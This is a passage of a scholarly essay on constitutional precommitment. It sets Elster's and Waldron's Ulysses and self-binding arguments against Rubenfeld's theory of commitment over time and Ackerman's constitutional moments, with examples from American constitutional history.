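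Much then depends on how easily she can take them back. Kis says amendment should be hard, but within reach of a broad and lasting coalition that opposes a judgment. Under Article V, even such a coalition can fail, so his defence supports judicial review under a constitution that is easier to amend than the American one.

### The believer and her library

Even a friend with an exact order may have good reason to stop following it. Waldron's other example is Bridget, who has long been torn between different views of religion. One day she commits to a strict faith in a personal God. She locks up the theological books that fed her doubts, gives the key to a friend, and tells him never to return it, even if she asks. Some months later her doubts come back, and she asks for the key.

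The friend at the party could refuse because drink had impaired the woman's judgment, but Bridget's judgment is as good as it was when she locked the library. Waldron argues that if her friend refuses, he is taking sides between two views she has held in good faith and prolonging the temporary advantage that one of them had on a particular day.

Bridget's case resembles that of the Russian nobleman, who feared losing his ideals. Elster sets the nobleman aside because he thinks such cases have no constitutional counterpart. This seems wrong, since drafters often fear that later citizens will calmly come to hold different values, as the delegates do in Elster's own property example.

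Defenders of entrenchment often describe the constitution as Peter sober and the electorate as Peter drunk, a comparison that Holmes discusses. Consani (2015) explains in *Constitutional precommitment and collective autonomy* that Holmes prefers a milder one, in which we put the alarm clock across the room so that we have to get up to switch it off. Holmes also argues that fixed procedures enable a people to decide anything at all. But the alarm clock comparison still fits only if the person in bed is failing to do what she really wants. Waldron thinks this is usually false of citizens who disagree about abortion or about what free speech covers. On his view, as Kis reports it, the founders and a later majority differ only in how opinions are distributed, and nothing makes the earlier distribution the people's genuine opinion and the later one a lapse.

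Waldron's argument therefore doesn't depend on denying that the people is one agent, since Bridget is one agent and her friend should probably still give her the key. If anything, she had a better claim to bind herself than the founders did, because she was of one mind when she locked the library, while the American states were divided over the Constitution when they ratified it.

Majorities do sometimes panic. According to Kis, Waldron answers that panics pass, so a delay is enough and a majority can still make the final decision. Some countries do roughly this, such as Sweden, where two successive parliaments must pass a constitutional amendment.

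Elster distinguishes passing passions from lasting ones, such as ethnic hatred or religious fanaticism, which no delay will cool. He suggests that supermajorities may help against lasting passions, though he sees problems with the idea. One problem is that the comparison with Ulysses fails here. Ulysses could overrule himself because he would be glad of the ropes once the enchantment ended, but a majority that hates a minority for a century may never be glad it was restrained. There is still an excellent reason to protect the minority, and Consani objects that Waldron would have to call it democratic if a majority stripped a minority of its rights. But the reason is that some people need protection from others, which has nothing to do with self-binding.

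### A sober government that needs to be tied

Waldron's contrast between impaired judgment and honest disagreement leaves out another reason for binding oneself, which Elster illustrates with central banks. Suppose a government controls the money supply, and through it inflation. If it announces that there will be no inflation, and unions and employers believe it when they agree on wages, the government can then create jobs by letting prices rise, because the agreed wages will be worth less and workers will be cheaper to hire. But unions and employers can work this out in advance, so they don't believe the announcement and set wages high enough to allow for the inflation they expect. The country then gets the inflation without the extra jobs.

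The government would do better if it could give up control of the money supply, for example to an independent bank, because others could then believe its announcement. The Czech Republic put its central bank's independence into the constitution. The government needs this constraint because others know it is clever enough to break its word when that would serve its aims, even though it isn't drunk, enchanted or in a panic and its aims haven't changed.

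So a clear-headed person, firm or people can have good reason to bind its later, equally clear-headed self. This is a gap in Waldron's case, but the argument applies only to rules that work because somebody relies on them, such as a guarantee that the state will not seize foreign investments, or a promise of toleration that persuades a persecuted sect to immigrate. It probably does not apply to a ban on an established church in a country where nobody moved or invested because of the ban. People who have relied on a rule are much like creditors, and can object if the people that made it tries to release itself. The commitment is then closer to a promise than to Ulysses' order, which was for his own benefit and which he could cancel once he was safe.

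### Which Ulysses should the crew trust?

Krzysztof Pelc, a professor of international relations at Oxford, gave a lecture on self-binding in November 2025. According to *Lester B. Pearson Inaugural Lecture*, from Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations, he asked why governments, like people, make plans and then sabotage them, for example by printing money before an election or stirring up a majority against a minority. He also asked when self-imposed limits make us freer and when they become a form of domination. In an essay adapted from the lecture and titled *Ulysses Unbound*, like Elster's book, Pelc raises a question he often discusses with his graduate students: how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust?

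People who must choose between someone's earlier and later judgments can't simply trust the earlier one. Darius was right to regret signing the decree. Ulysses stayed a year on Circe's island before he sailed for the Sirens, and his crew had to remind him of home. If he had ordered them on his first evening there to ignore any later talk of leaving, obeying would not have helped him.

The crew have better evidence than the order in which the two Ulysses spoke. The earlier Ulysses predicted what the later one would ask for and explained why. His information came from Circe, who had no part in the quarrel between them, and the bones of dead sailors lie around the Sirens for anyone to see. The later Ulysses asks to be untied, but he doesn't claim that Circe was mistaken or that the rocks are safe.

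Predicting a later request isn't enough to make a case like Ulysses', since Bridget also predicted that she would ask for the key. The comparison depends on whether the later request comes with reasons that someone could examine. A government that prints money before an election rarely defends it as a way of winning votes, so a rule against it plausibly resembles Ulysses' ropes. Citizens who have calmly turned against an old constitutional clause are more like Bridget, because they can offer reasons.

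This makes the wax in the crew's ears a less attractive model for judges, because it would keep out a good argument as well as the song. Judges with life tenure hear arguments in open court and at length, and then have to decide whether a new majority has been enchanted or persuaded. That takes judgment, so Waldron's complaint about the friend who decides for himself applies again. If the crew had used its own judgment about when to untie Ulysses, it would sometimes have been ruling him, and it could have avoided that only by keeping him tied up whatever he said.

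Homer's crew had an easier task than most judges because the danger ended once the ship was out of earshot of the Sirens. Some constitutional rules also apply only while a danger lasts. Elster notes that many constitutions forbid any amendment during a state of emergency. Such a ban restrains a people while it is frightened and frees it afterwards, although a government that can prolong the emergency can also prolong the ban. The rule giving American states equal votes in the Senate has no such end point.

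## Rubenfeld's theory of self-government over time

Elster and Waldron treat a constitution as an earlier choice that restrains a later one, and ask why the earlier choice should win. Rubenfeld, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, thinks this framing is mistaken. In his view, a people governs itself by making lasting commitments and living up to them over generations, not by following its will at any particular time, whether in 1788 or today. Rubenfeld (2001), in *Freedom and Time*, concludes that a constitution is democracy extended over time, rather than something that opposes democracy or merely makes it possible. If he is right, a court that strikes down a popular law is holding the people to a commitment it is still carrying out, rather than imposing a past generation's will on the present one.

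### Government by the people's voice

Rubenfeld argues against what he calls "speech-modelled" self-government, the view that a people governs itself to the extent that the law matches what it wants now. He chose the name because defenders of the view describe democracy as a kind of talk. Rousseau thought that no people could stay free if its language was useless for addressing a crowd. Schmitt thought that a people naturally expresses its will when a crowd shouts yes or no. Many recent theorists prefer calm public discussion, but they too model self-government on speech, which happens in the present. By that standard, an old constitution expresses only the will of people who have died.

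Originalists, who hold that judges should give the Constitution the meaning it had when the people adopted it, also trace its authority to the voice of the people, though a voice from the past. Rubenfeld reaches this point by asking why the original meaning matters to them. Robert Bork and Antonin Scalia, two judges who made originalism influential, answered that the public consented to the words as it understood them. An old dictionary is useful to them as evidence of what people at the time would have said they were agreeing to.

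Originalists then have to explain why an older voice should outrank today's. Bork answered that citizens who dislike their constitution can always amend it, but under Article V they often can't. In 1996 he proposed letting Congress override the Supreme Court's constitutional decisions. Rubenfeld thinks originalism was always heading toward this, because someone who believes in government by the living voice has no reason to let an older one prevail. This criticism doesn't apply to every originalist. Pettys reports that originalists also defend their method as the best way to stop judges from imposing their own preferences, and someone could accept that defence without believing that consent gives law its authority.

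Rubenfeld's *Reading the Constitution as Spoken* (1995) argues that two rival schools share the same model. One, associated with the legal scholar John Hart Ely, wants judges to keep the political process open so that today's voters can be heard. Rubenfeld objects that much of the Constitution, such as the ban on slavery, protects particular values rather than a process. The other school wants judges to speak for the people's evolving ideals, and he objects that judges have no special ability to do so. He also rejects Ackerman's idea that judges should listen for the people's voice in rare constitutional moments.

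Present approval of a constitution can't explain why it should limit a majority that has stopped approving of it. Rubenfeld (1997), in *On Fidelity in Constitutional Law*, supposes that most Americans approve of their constitution today. But if the Constitution got its authority from the present majority, a majority that wanted to establish a church or enslave a minority would violate no constitutional principle by doing so.

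### Why nobody can govern in the present alone

Rubenfeld gives three reasons why a people can't govern itself by its present will. One is that a majority can't exist until earlier rules have settled who may vote and how to count the votes. Holmes makes a similar argument, but Rubenfeld adds that the living must also learn from the past who they are and what political equality means.

That addition makes it harder to separate, as Waldron does, rules about who decides from rules about what they may decide. When the Fourteenth Amendment made Black Americans citizens, it settled a question of membership that was also one of the most bitterly contested moral questions in American politics. Still, the argument doesn't apply to rules that a majority could exist without.

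Another reason is that laws always apply to the future, so every government rules people partly by past decisions. Rubenfeld's parity argument against Jefferson also relies on this point. But ordinary statutes apply to the future too, and a simple majority can repeal them, so the need for lasting laws does not justify making laws hard to change.

The remaining reason is that human freedom consists in living under commitments one has made. Rubenfeld thinks someone who acts only on present wishes has the freedom of a stray dog. Most of the time we ask what to do as a friend, a parent or a doctor, roles we have taken on and mean to keep, rather than what would please us most now or what the best possible life would be. People who say they want to live in the moment usually mean something else. A father who cuts his working hours to be with his children isn't choosing the present over the future,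 because bringing up a child is about as long a project as anyone undertakes. If he attended to his children only when he enjoyed it, we would say he neglected them.

Rubenfeld admits that his 1998 article has no room to argue properly for any of the three claims. The claim about freedom is the most open to doubt, since a person can have few lasting commitments and still lead a recognisably human life. Yet entrenchment depends on it, because the other two arguments show that a people needs some inherited rules and that its laws must last for a while. Only the claim about freedom gives a people a reason to keep a substantive rule that most of its members now want to drop, but that claim is about individuals.

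### What a commitment is

The middle part of *Freedom and Time* covers commitment, the self, and the people, in that order. Church (2005) quotes these chapters at length in *Answering the Dispersed Self and Nation*, a response published in the *Journal of Law and Religion*.

For Rubenfeld, someone who makes a commitment throws herself into a lasting engagement with something at least partly outside her, such as a marriage, a child or a cause. Commitment always involves feeling, and although it can be rational, she couldn't fully justify it by adding up costs and benefits. A woman who takes a job for the salary and will leave for a better one has made a choice but not a commitment in this sense.

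The object of a commitment is outside the person, so the commitment's meaning doesn't depend only on what she had in mind when she made it. Rubenfeld's favourite example is having a child. Parents who ask what they owe their daughter learn little from recalling what they were thinking before she was born. If she falls ill and needs years of care, they can't excuse themselves by saying that they had pictured a healthy child. They are asking what this family means in their own lives, not what parenthood would require of any rational being, and they work out the answer partly by living in the family.

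Rubenfeld distinguishes commitment from the precommitment of Ulysses. When Ulysses had himself tied up, his will in the morning controlled his body in the afternoon, and the crew only had to carry out an order. Rubenfeld denies that a constitution should work this way. He rejects the idea that constitutional limits are, at best, one majority's attempt to restrain the next, and he says that self-government over time doesn't mean imposing one moment's will on the rest of a nation's future. On his account, neither the earlier will nor the later one has final authority, because the commitment binds both.

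Some objections to the Ulysses comparison therefore don't apply to Rubenfeld's theory. Waldron complained that a judge who applies an abstract principle is like a friend who is holding someone's car keys and uses his own judgment about whether to return them. For Rubenfeld, a commitment always needs interpreting, so using judgment isn't in itself a departure from it. Elster pointed out that a society has no mast to tie itself to, but people keep commitments without external restraints, as faithful husbands do.

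Hobbes raised an older objection that is harder to avoid. He argued that whoever can bind can also release, so a person bound only to himself is not bound at all. Rubenfeld quotes this argument and says American constitutional thought has never answered it. His own answer would have to rely on the part of a commitment that lies outside the self. A father can't release himself from looking after his daughter, because she has a claim on him, but he can drop a promise to himself to learn the cello whenever he likes. Rubenfeld himself says people are free in most cases to repudiate their commitments entirely.

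Constitutional guarantees often look more like the duty to the daughter, because a majority that dropped equal protection would wrong the people it protects even if no earlier generation had promised them anything. Rubenfeld could reply that a commitment still adds something, since adopting a child makes a man owe her more than he owes other children. That is true, and a nation that guarantees equal treatment and then withdraws it likewise commits a betrayal as well as an injustice. But this argument works only if the nation that withdraws the guarantee is the same one that gave it.

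### From a person to a people

In the case of individual persons, Rubenfeld has to answer Parfit's view that being the same person is only a matter of certain continuities. As Church reads the chapter on the self, Rubenfeld points to how people live rather than to some deeper fact that makes a woman of seventy the same person as a student of twenty. People make plans, keep promises and regret what they did years ago, and none of this would make sense if each of them were a series of momentary selves. The argument is circular, since it appeals to our understanding of ourselves as lasting to show that we last, but Church considers the circularity harmless.

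In the chapter "Popularity", by which he means being a people, Rubenfeld claims to offer only a rough working account. He adds that we believe persons exist even though we have no agreed theory of what a person is. If a person needs no deeper fact to exist, perhaps a people doesn't either. Rubenfeld then drops the usual requirement that a people must have a will. He says anything can be a political subject if it has "the capacity to give itself a commitment".

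Rubenfeld contrasts two pictures of self-government. In one, citizens gather regularly to declare what they want, and the government does it. In the other, they struggle slowly to write down long-term principles and then try to live by them. The second picture makes his task easier in one respect, because it doesn't require unanimity at any moment. Citizens who disagree about most things may have no common will today, but over several years they can argue, campaign, adopt a text and begin to live under it. They still need some procedure for deciding when a text counts as the people's own, so the problem of who chose the procedure remains.

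According to Rubenfeld, many persons are one people because they live together over time under a particular political and legal order. They needn't share ancestry, religion or a sense of purpose. Someone can belong to several peoples at once. For example, a resident of Dallas lives under the laws of both Texas and the United States. New members are born into the order or join it, and the people lasts as members come and go.

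This broad definition has awkward results. The slaves of 1787 lived under the American political and legal order, so they belonged to the people, though they had no say in ratifying the Constitution. Rubenfeld would then have to say that a people that included them committed itself to letting the slave trade continue until 1808. He accepts that peoples usually begin in force. But he argues that a people formed by violence can still write its own principles of equality, just as a person who did not choose to be born can later become the author of her commitments.

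Church replies that Rubenfeld never explains how time cleanses the violence of the founding, and that Americans tend to forget that violence. He has a point, because enslavement, unlike birth, is an injury. Rubenfeld's defence fits 1868 better than 1787, because by 1868 some former slaves were voting and sitting in the conventions that wrote new state constitutions across the South. But many Southern states ratified the Fourteenth Amendment only because Congress had made ratification a condition of regaining full membership of the Union.

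The definition also brings back the difficulty with Aristotle's chorus. If a shared order makes Americans one people, their being one people can't be the reason they must keep that order. If Rubenfeld avoids this by counting the states, the courts and most of the ordinary law as part of the order, he meets the difficulty with Grotius instead, because a people that can survive a new constitution needn't keep the old one to remain itself. He says in the 1997 article that to support his picture he would have to show that a people can exist over time, and he leaves this for another occasion. The rough account in the book partly fills the gap, but it mostly covers who is living under the commitment, and much less why they should regard it as theirs.

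### The Black Codes and *Bradwell v. Illinois*

Rubenfeld's theory also includes a method for judges. He thinks a constitutional right begins with a decision that certain things must never happen again. The people who fight for the right have particular abuses in mind, which he calls its paradigm cases. Judges must always treat these cases as forbidden, then find a principle that explains why and apply it to new cases, even if the drafters would have disliked the result.

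So whatever the drafters meant to forbid stays forbidden, but what they expected to remain legal counts for little or nothing. Suppose a man loses his savings at the racetrack and gives up gambling. The same week he buys a lottery ticket, which he doesn't think of as gambling. Years later he may decide that his commitment covers lottery tickets too, but no interpretation of it could let him go back to the racetrack. For clauses that give the government a power, Rubenfeld reverses the rule, so what the drafters most wanted to allow is fixed.

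The Fourteenth Amendment guarantees everyone the equal protection of the laws. Its paradigm cases are the Black Codes, which Southern states passed just after the Civil War to keep freed slaves from owning land, serving on juries or choosing their work. Rubenfeld imagines that in 1999 Alabama barred Black citizens from the legal profession, from juries and from owning property, and that the Supreme Court upheld the law. The decision would be unjust, but he thinks it would also plainly misread the amendment, whatever one thought about justice. He argues that other theories miss this. A judge who follows only the drafters' general purposes could be persuaded by some new racial theory that "equal" treatment permits such a law, and a judge who follows current values has no safeguard if those values become unjust.

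In *Bradwell v. Illinois* (1873) the Court let Illinois refuse Myra Bradwell a licence to practise law because she was a woman. Rubenfeld grants that this fitted what Americans had understood the Fourteenth Amendment to mean. Bradwell relied on a different clause, which protects the privileges of citizens, but he notes that the Court had just made clear that an equal protection claim like hers would also fail. He argues against the result by starting from the Black Codes. Since the amendment forbids a state to shut Black people out of the professions, anyone who thinks a state may shut women out must explain the difference. Justice Joseph Bradley, writing for himself and two colleagues, explained that women were too timid for such work, that men were their protectors, and that the Creator had given them a different mission. But defenders of slavery and the Black Codes had said similar things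 about Black people. If such reasons were good enough, they would also justify the laws that the amendment exists to forbid.

This argument is strong because it doesn't depend on anyone in 1868 having wanted women lawyers, but it isn't quite conclusive. A narrow principle, that states may not discriminate by race, also explains what was wrong with the Black Codes, and it would leave Bradwell without a licence. Rubenfeld concedes that the paradigm cases rule out many interpretations but leave more than one. A judge must still make a moral judgment about which principle makes the guarantee worth having fought for.

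Two judges who both accepted Rubenfeld's method could still disagree about affirmative action. He reports that in 1867 Congress gave money to "destitute colored" people in the District of Columbia, so an honest originalist couldn't say that the public of that time understood equal protection to rule out all racial preferences. Under his own method, the answer depends instead on what the Black Codes stand for, together with the segregation laws that the Court struck down in the twentieth century, which he counts as later paradigm cases. They might stand for a ban on all racial classification, or for a ban on treating one race as a lower caste. He favours the ban on caste but doesn't think the question is easy. Church suspects that Rubenfeld, in his treatment of race and privacy, makes and drops distinctions to reach the results he wants.

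Paulsen (2006) complains that Rubenfeld's approach gives too little attention to the Constitution's text, structure and history. Rubenfeld's paradigm cases are history, but he takes the drafters' prohibitions seriously and mostly ignores their permissions, which were sometimes part of the bargain. In 1866 Senator Jacob Howard, who introduced the Fourteenth Amendment in the Senate, assured his colleagues that its first section would not give anyone the right to vote. If some of them supported it for that reason, a later court that found such a right there would be extending the commitment past a limit its makers set. Rubenfeld's comparison with parents doesn't answer this objection, because parents who discover that a child needs more than they expected never made a deal with anyone about what she would not need.

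### Who should interpret the commitment?

Pettys changes the story of Odysseus to make a related complaint. In his version, Odysseus tells the crew to take all reasonable steps to avoid the dangers ahead, instead of ordering them to tie him to the mast. The sailors would argue about what he meant, and whatever most of them decided would probably reflect their preferences as much as his. Pettys is defending popular constitutionalism, the view that citizens, not courts, should have the final say on what the Constitution means. Its supporters would ask Odysseus himself, which in politics means asking the people.

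Rubenfeld can reply that asking wouldn't settle what a commitment means, because its meaning isn't a fact about someone's state of mind. We are also bad judges of our own commitments. In *Freedom and Time* he remarks that nearly everyone finds a way to believe that what he wants to do is consistent with what he has promised. He thinks a nation is better off than an individual in this respect, because it can leave the interpretation to judges who are somewhat protected from the wishes of the moment.

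This makes judges less like Ulysses' crew and more like a tactless friend who tells a man that he is neglecting his family. But the friend doesn't get to decide what the man does next. Rubenfeld's theory gives a good reason to have someone other than the current majority say what the commitment requires, but a weaker reason to make that person's answer final. Church adds that if a nation needs others to keep it honest, so does an individual, and that Rubenfeld doesn't pursue this point. A person who makes commitments alone and is the only judge of whether she has kept them can't tell whether she is deceiving herself.

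### How a constitutional commitment can fail

Rubenfeld names two ways self-government over time can break down. Judges can change a commitment so much that it is no longer the one the nation wrote down, or the people can change so much that they no longer recognise the commitment, however well the judges have interpreted it. He thinks neither failure would prove that constitutions and democracy conflict, since any attempt at freedom can fail, as a marriage can.

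Rubenfeld uses the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one at a time, to explain how judges go wrong. A man can change his commitment to his family in the same gradual way, until he lives three thousand miles away and telephones every six months without ever having decided to leave. Judges may not change a constitutional commitment like this. An unbroken chain of small changes isn't enough to preserve it, because day also turns into night by small changes. In Parfit's terms, Rubenfeld requires direct connection as well as continuity. The paradigm cases supply that connection, since a judge today can compare a new law with the Black Codes themselves. The people has no such direct link to 1868, because none of its present members were alive then, so in this sense the commitment has persisted better than the people has.

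*Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell* (1934) may be an example of judges failing to uphold a constitutional commitment. During the Depression, the Supreme Court upheld a Minnesota law that gave people who had fallen behind on their mortgages more time before they lost their homes and farms. The Contracts Clause forbids states to weaken the obligation of contracts, and its drafters had debtor-relief laws in mind. By Rubenfeld's method, such laws look like the clause's paradigm cases, so the Court seems to have given up the core of the commitment, even though the farmers badly needed the time.

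It is harder to tell when a people has stopped recognising a commitment. Between 1896, when the Court approved segregated railway carriages, and 1954, when it ruled against segregated schools, much of the country acted as if equal protection meant very little. If law gets its authority from present will, the guarantee had more or less lapsed. Rubenfeld can give the better answer that the nation was breaking its own commitment all that time, which is how many Americans now see it and how Black campaigners described it then.

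But Rubenfeld needs a way to distinguish a people that is breaking a commitment from one that has given it up. With a person, we look for signs such as guilt, excuses and hypocrisy. The segregationists did make excuses, for example by claiming that separate facilities were equal, which suggests they still felt they had to answer to the guarantee. If most citizens have openly and calmly rejected a clause for a hundred years, as in Tremmel's imaginary case, there are no such signs. By Rubenfeld's own account, that people may no longer recognise the commitment, even though a supermajority rule keeps the clause in force. If so, his theory gives no reason to keep enforcing it.

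Rubenfeld concedes more to the living than he seems to. On his theory, a majority can't cancel a commitment just by changing its mind, but a people that has permanently changed is living under a rule that is no longer its own. The theory supports a constitution that makes repudiation slow, but it doesn't obviously support one that lets thirteen states block it forever. Rubenfeld allows individuals to leave their commitments, and that right would be worth little if they needed the consent of three quarters of their relatives.

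### Remembering a promise and inheriting one

Pettys rejects five defences of originalism, the last of which is that all Americans, from the founders to the present, form one "transtemporal national self". The legal scholar Paul Kahn, whom Pettys follows here, sums up this belief as "we are them" and calls it a myth. Pettys thinks the idea is only an analogy that encourages Americans to see themselves in a certain way. It may please someone who already feels joined to the founders, but it gives others no reason to accept it. People can reject it and remember that they are free to choose a different political order, not only to make choices within the one they have.

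Part of this objection doesn't apply to Rubenfeld, because he never claims that the founders' understanding should settle what the Constitution means today. He also has an answer to the citizen who feels no connection to the founders. On his account, belonging to a people depends on living under its political and legal order, not on how anyone feels about it. A man who thinks the founders have nothing to do with him still votes, owns property and goes to court under American law. But this shows only that the commitment governs him. Pettys asked why such a man should think of himself as one of the people who made it.

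A person and a people differ most obviously in how they know about their past. A woman who made a promise at twenty can remember making it and be ashamed of herself if she breaks it. A citizen learns at school that people she never met made a promise in 1868, which she has inherited much as she might inherit a house or a debt.

Rubenfeld could say that a commitment can bind someone who has forgotten making it. A man who guaranteed a friend's loan fifteen years ago and has since forgotten it still owes the money when the bank produces his signature. Rubenfeld thinks that human beings relate to themselves over time through writing, and a written constitution could do for a people what memory does for a person. But the signature shows that the man owes the money because we have other grounds for believing that he is the person who signed. If the signature were his grandfather's, it would show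 that his grandfather had made a promise, not that he had.

Rubenfeld might say instead that individuals also inherit much of what they are. He quotes the French philosopher Jacques Derrida's remark that our being is "first of all inheritance", and denies that anyone creates herself from nothing. A girl brought up in a religion didn't choose it, but at thirty it may still be one of her deepest commitments. Church, who draws on the theologian Stanley Hauerwas, thinks Rubenfeld should go further. For Hauerwas, we make our lives our own mainly by looking back and accepting what we did not freely choose. This probably describes how most patriotic citizens relate to their constitution. But it changes Rubenfeld's theory, which held that people are free when they live under commitments they have given themselves. A woman who accepts the religion of her childhood has accepted something that others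 gave her, and few of us would accuse her of breaking her word if she left it.

Rubenfeld's best reply may be that the people made the commitment, so individual citizens need not have made it or remember it. An orchestra that has agreed to play in Vienna next spring must play there even if half its violinists joined after it signed the contract, because the orchestra itself made the agreement. The example shows that a group can have a commitment that few or none of its members made, and it helps Rubenfeld if a people is enough like an orchestra.

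The orchestra example also shows that a member needs her own reason to keep the group's commitment. The new violinist has a reason to go to Vienna because she chose to join the orchestra, which pays her, and if she hates the idea she can resign before the spring. An American born in Ohio in 2008, who can first vote in 2026, didn't choose to join her people. She may well find good reasons to support the promise of equal protection, but the fact that her people made it before her great-grandparents were born isn't obviously one of them.

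## Ackerman's constitutional moments

In Rubenfeld's theory, most citizens live under commitments that earlier generations made. Bruce Ackerman, his colleague at Yale, gives later generations a larger role. He thinks the American people has remade its constitution several times, once within living memory, and can do so again without a formal amendment.

In *The Living Constitution*, Ackerman (2007) imagines a conversation with Alfarabi, a brilliant foreign lawyer who has studied the text of the Constitution but knows little American history. Alfarabi reads the 1933 amendment that ended Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol, and concludes that Americans had turned against federal regulation. The next amendment limits presidents to two terms, which seems to confirm that they wanted weaker government. But under Franklin Roosevelt, president from 1933 to 1945, the federal government took on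 wide powers over the economy, and voters kept re-electing him. Ackerman thinks formal amendments have failed to record the country's great constitutional decisions since then.

He blames Article V, which leaves the final decision on amendments to the states, although most Americans now think of themselves as Americans first and Californians or Georgians second. When he wrote, the thirteen least populous states held about 4.5 per cent of the population, so fewer than 3 per cent of Americans could block an amendment if they formed majorities in those states.

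### Normal politics and higher lawmaking

Ackerman calls the American system a dualist democracy. According to The New Republic's *New Deals*, a review of the first volume of his *We the People* (1991), he means that it allows two kinds of politics. In normal politics, representatives bargain and pass laws while most citizens pay little attention. In rare periods of constitutional politics, which he also calls higher lawmaking, a mobilised public debates and settles fundamental principles. Ackerman rejects both "monist" views, which put all politics on one level, and the hope that citizens will take part in politics all the time.

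Ackerman doesn't blame citizens for ignoring Washington, since they are busy with work and private life. But their inattention lets politicians pass laws that the public would reject if it were watching. He therefore argues that winning an ordinary election doesn't entitle anyone to undo what the people settled after years of debate.

Ackerman's ordinary voter is like a busy woman who signs whatever her accountant puts in front of her. If the accountant then claims that she agreed to sell her house, it is reasonable to ask whether she knew what she was signing. Waldron's contrast between impaired judgment and honest disagreement doesn't cover this case. The voter's judgment isn't impaired like drunk Peter's, but she also hasn't thought hard about the question, as Bridget had before she asked for the key to her library.

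### How the New Deal became constitutional law

Ackerman divides a constitutional moment into five stages. His main modern example is the New Deal, Roosevelt's programme of economic regulation and social insurance during the Great Depression.

| Stage | What happens | In the New Deal |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling | A leading institution or an election puts a reform agenda at the centre of debate | Voters elect Roosevelt in 1932 |
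| Proposing | Reformers offer definite measures and opponents resist | Congress passes recovery laws, and the Supreme Court strikes several down in 1935 and 1936 |
| Triggering | A decisive election gives the reformers a mandate | Roosevelt wins 46 of the 48 states in 1936 |
| Ratifying | The institution that resisted gives way | The Court begins to uphold New Deal laws in 1937 |
| Consolidating | Courts and former opponents treat the new principles as settled | Roosevelt's appointees extend the rulings, and his Republican rival in 1940 accepts much of the programme |

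In Ackerman's view, the signal came when voters rejected President Hoover's response to the stock market crash of 1929, not with the crash itself, because Hoover then had three years to show that his response was good enough. In February 1937 Roosevelt asked Congress to let him appoint up to six more justices. He had in mind the British prime minister Asquith, who overcame the House of Lords by getting the King to promise enough new Liberal peers to outvote it. Neither leader had to carry out his threat. Some justices had changed course after Roosevelt's landslide but before he announced his plan, when the Court voted privately to uphold a state minimum wage. By 1942 the Court was letting Congress limit how much wheat a farmer grew to feed his own animals.

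*We the People* treats this as an amendment in all but form. The New Republic's reviewer thinks ordinary interpretation explains it better. On this account, the Constitution had always let Congress regulate commerce between the states, and judges only had to apply that power to a 1930s economy in which a strike at one Pennsylvania steelworks could affect the whole country. Ackerman calls such accounts "myths of rediscovery", in which the justices recognize what the Constitution had meant all along and the voters of the 1930s play no part.

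If the reviewer is right, the people made no higher law in the 1930s. Their representatives passed statutes and their judges reinterpreted a clause. The reviewer also doubts that politics divides so sharply into two kinds, and thinks a continuum of more and less principled debate is a more accurate picture.

### The Founding, Reconstruction and civil rights

Ackerman finds the same stages at the Founding and during Reconstruction, the years after the Civil War. In Rakove's summary of the theory, in *The super-legality of the Constitution*, each transformation began illegally and gained its authority from the political victories that followed. The Philadelphia convention ignored the unanimity rule in the Articles of Confederation and declared that ratification by nine states was enough. George Washington took office as president in 1789 while North Carolina and Rhode Island were still outside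 the union. Rakove, a historian of the founding period, replies that the Constitution's authority didn't come from political success alone, because the framers could also draw on new ideas Americans had worked out since 1776 about what made a constitution valid.

The civil rights era began with a signal from the Supreme Court instead of a president. *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), which held segregated schools unconstitutional, started a national argument that reached churches, workplaces and bars. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964, Lyndon Johnson won that year's election by a landslide over an opponent who had voted against the act, and the Voting Rights Act followed in 1965. Richard Nixon, a Republican, continued to enforce both. Ackerman argues that the statutes of the 1960s served the same function as the amendments of the 1860s, and that courts should give them similar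 weight.

Many movements fail. The Populists of the 1890s lost, and Ackerman thinks Ronald Reagan's presidency signalled a fundamental change but never won decisive support for it. He also says higher lawmaking takes "a decade or two", so "moment" is a misleading name for it.

### What courts do between moments

Ackerman gives the courts the task of defending a moment's results, after it passes, against politicians who have not earned the authority to change them. When judges strike down a statute, they make the living think harder before revising what an earlier generation decided. The living can still revise it, but only by going through the stages themselves.

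Judges must also fit together principles from different generations. The New Republic gives several of Ackerman's examples. The founders protected contract and property, and Reconstruction added an ideal of free labour. In his view, early twentieth-century judges who struck down limits on working hours combined the two plausibly. The New Deal then removed most protection for economic freedom, so judges had to decide what remained of the founders' concern for private life. In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965) the Court answered by protecting a married couple's right to use contraceptives. Ackerman reads *Brown* in a similar way. In 1896 the Court could treat segregation as a matter of private attitudes, but after the New Deal, Americans were used to holding the government responsible for what its institutions did, and public schools were plainly government institutions.

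This resembles what Ann's committee did when it had to reconcile inconsistent votes. But the committee's members chose which vote to give up, while here judges choose, and most of the people whose decisions they are reconciling have died. If consistency over time makes a group an agent, the Supreme Court has a better claim to be that agent than the people does.

### Who is asleep?

The New Deal began about sixty years after the main work of Reconstruction ended. If the people acted in both, something must have lasted in between.

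Grewal and Purdy (2018) take up this question in *The Original Theory of Constitutionalism*, a review of the historian Richard Tuck's *The Sleeping Sovereign* (2016). Tuck traces modern democracy to the distinction between sovereignty, the power to make fundamental law, and government, the day-to-day running of the state. Hobbes illustrated the distinction with a king who falls asleep. The king's ministers carry out his orders while he sleeps without becoming kings themselves, and he takes charge again when he wakes. A people too large and busy to govern itself daily could be sovereign in the same way, by voting on its constitution and leaving the rest to officials. In 1778 Massachusetts held what Grewal and Purdy call the first constitutional plebiscite.

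A sleeping king keeps his body and memory, so nobody doubts that he is the same man when he wakes, but a people loses its members while it sleeps. In the overlap model, none of the adults of 1788 were left in 1868, and none of those of 1868 were left in 1937. About 55 per cent of the adults of 1964 had been adults in 1937, so only the civil rights era shared many adults with the constitutional moment before it.

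Hobbes thought a people could persist between assemblies without the same members returning. He imagined a people that elects a king for life. If it has fixed a time and place to meet after his death, it remains sovereign throughout his reign. If it disperses without doing so, it stops being a people and becomes a crowd. The people lasts between assemblies through its arrangement to meet again. This is close to Pettit's view that a group agent needs standing procedures, and it would let a people survive the replacement of all its members.

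Hobbes thought that a commonwealth, like a man, is dead if it sleeps without waking. Grewal and Purdy doubt that the American people meets his condition. They describe the sovereign as in a coma, or imprisoned by the act that created it, because Article V makes the Constitution so hard to amend. The states have ratified an amendment through specially elected conventions only once, to end Prohibition.

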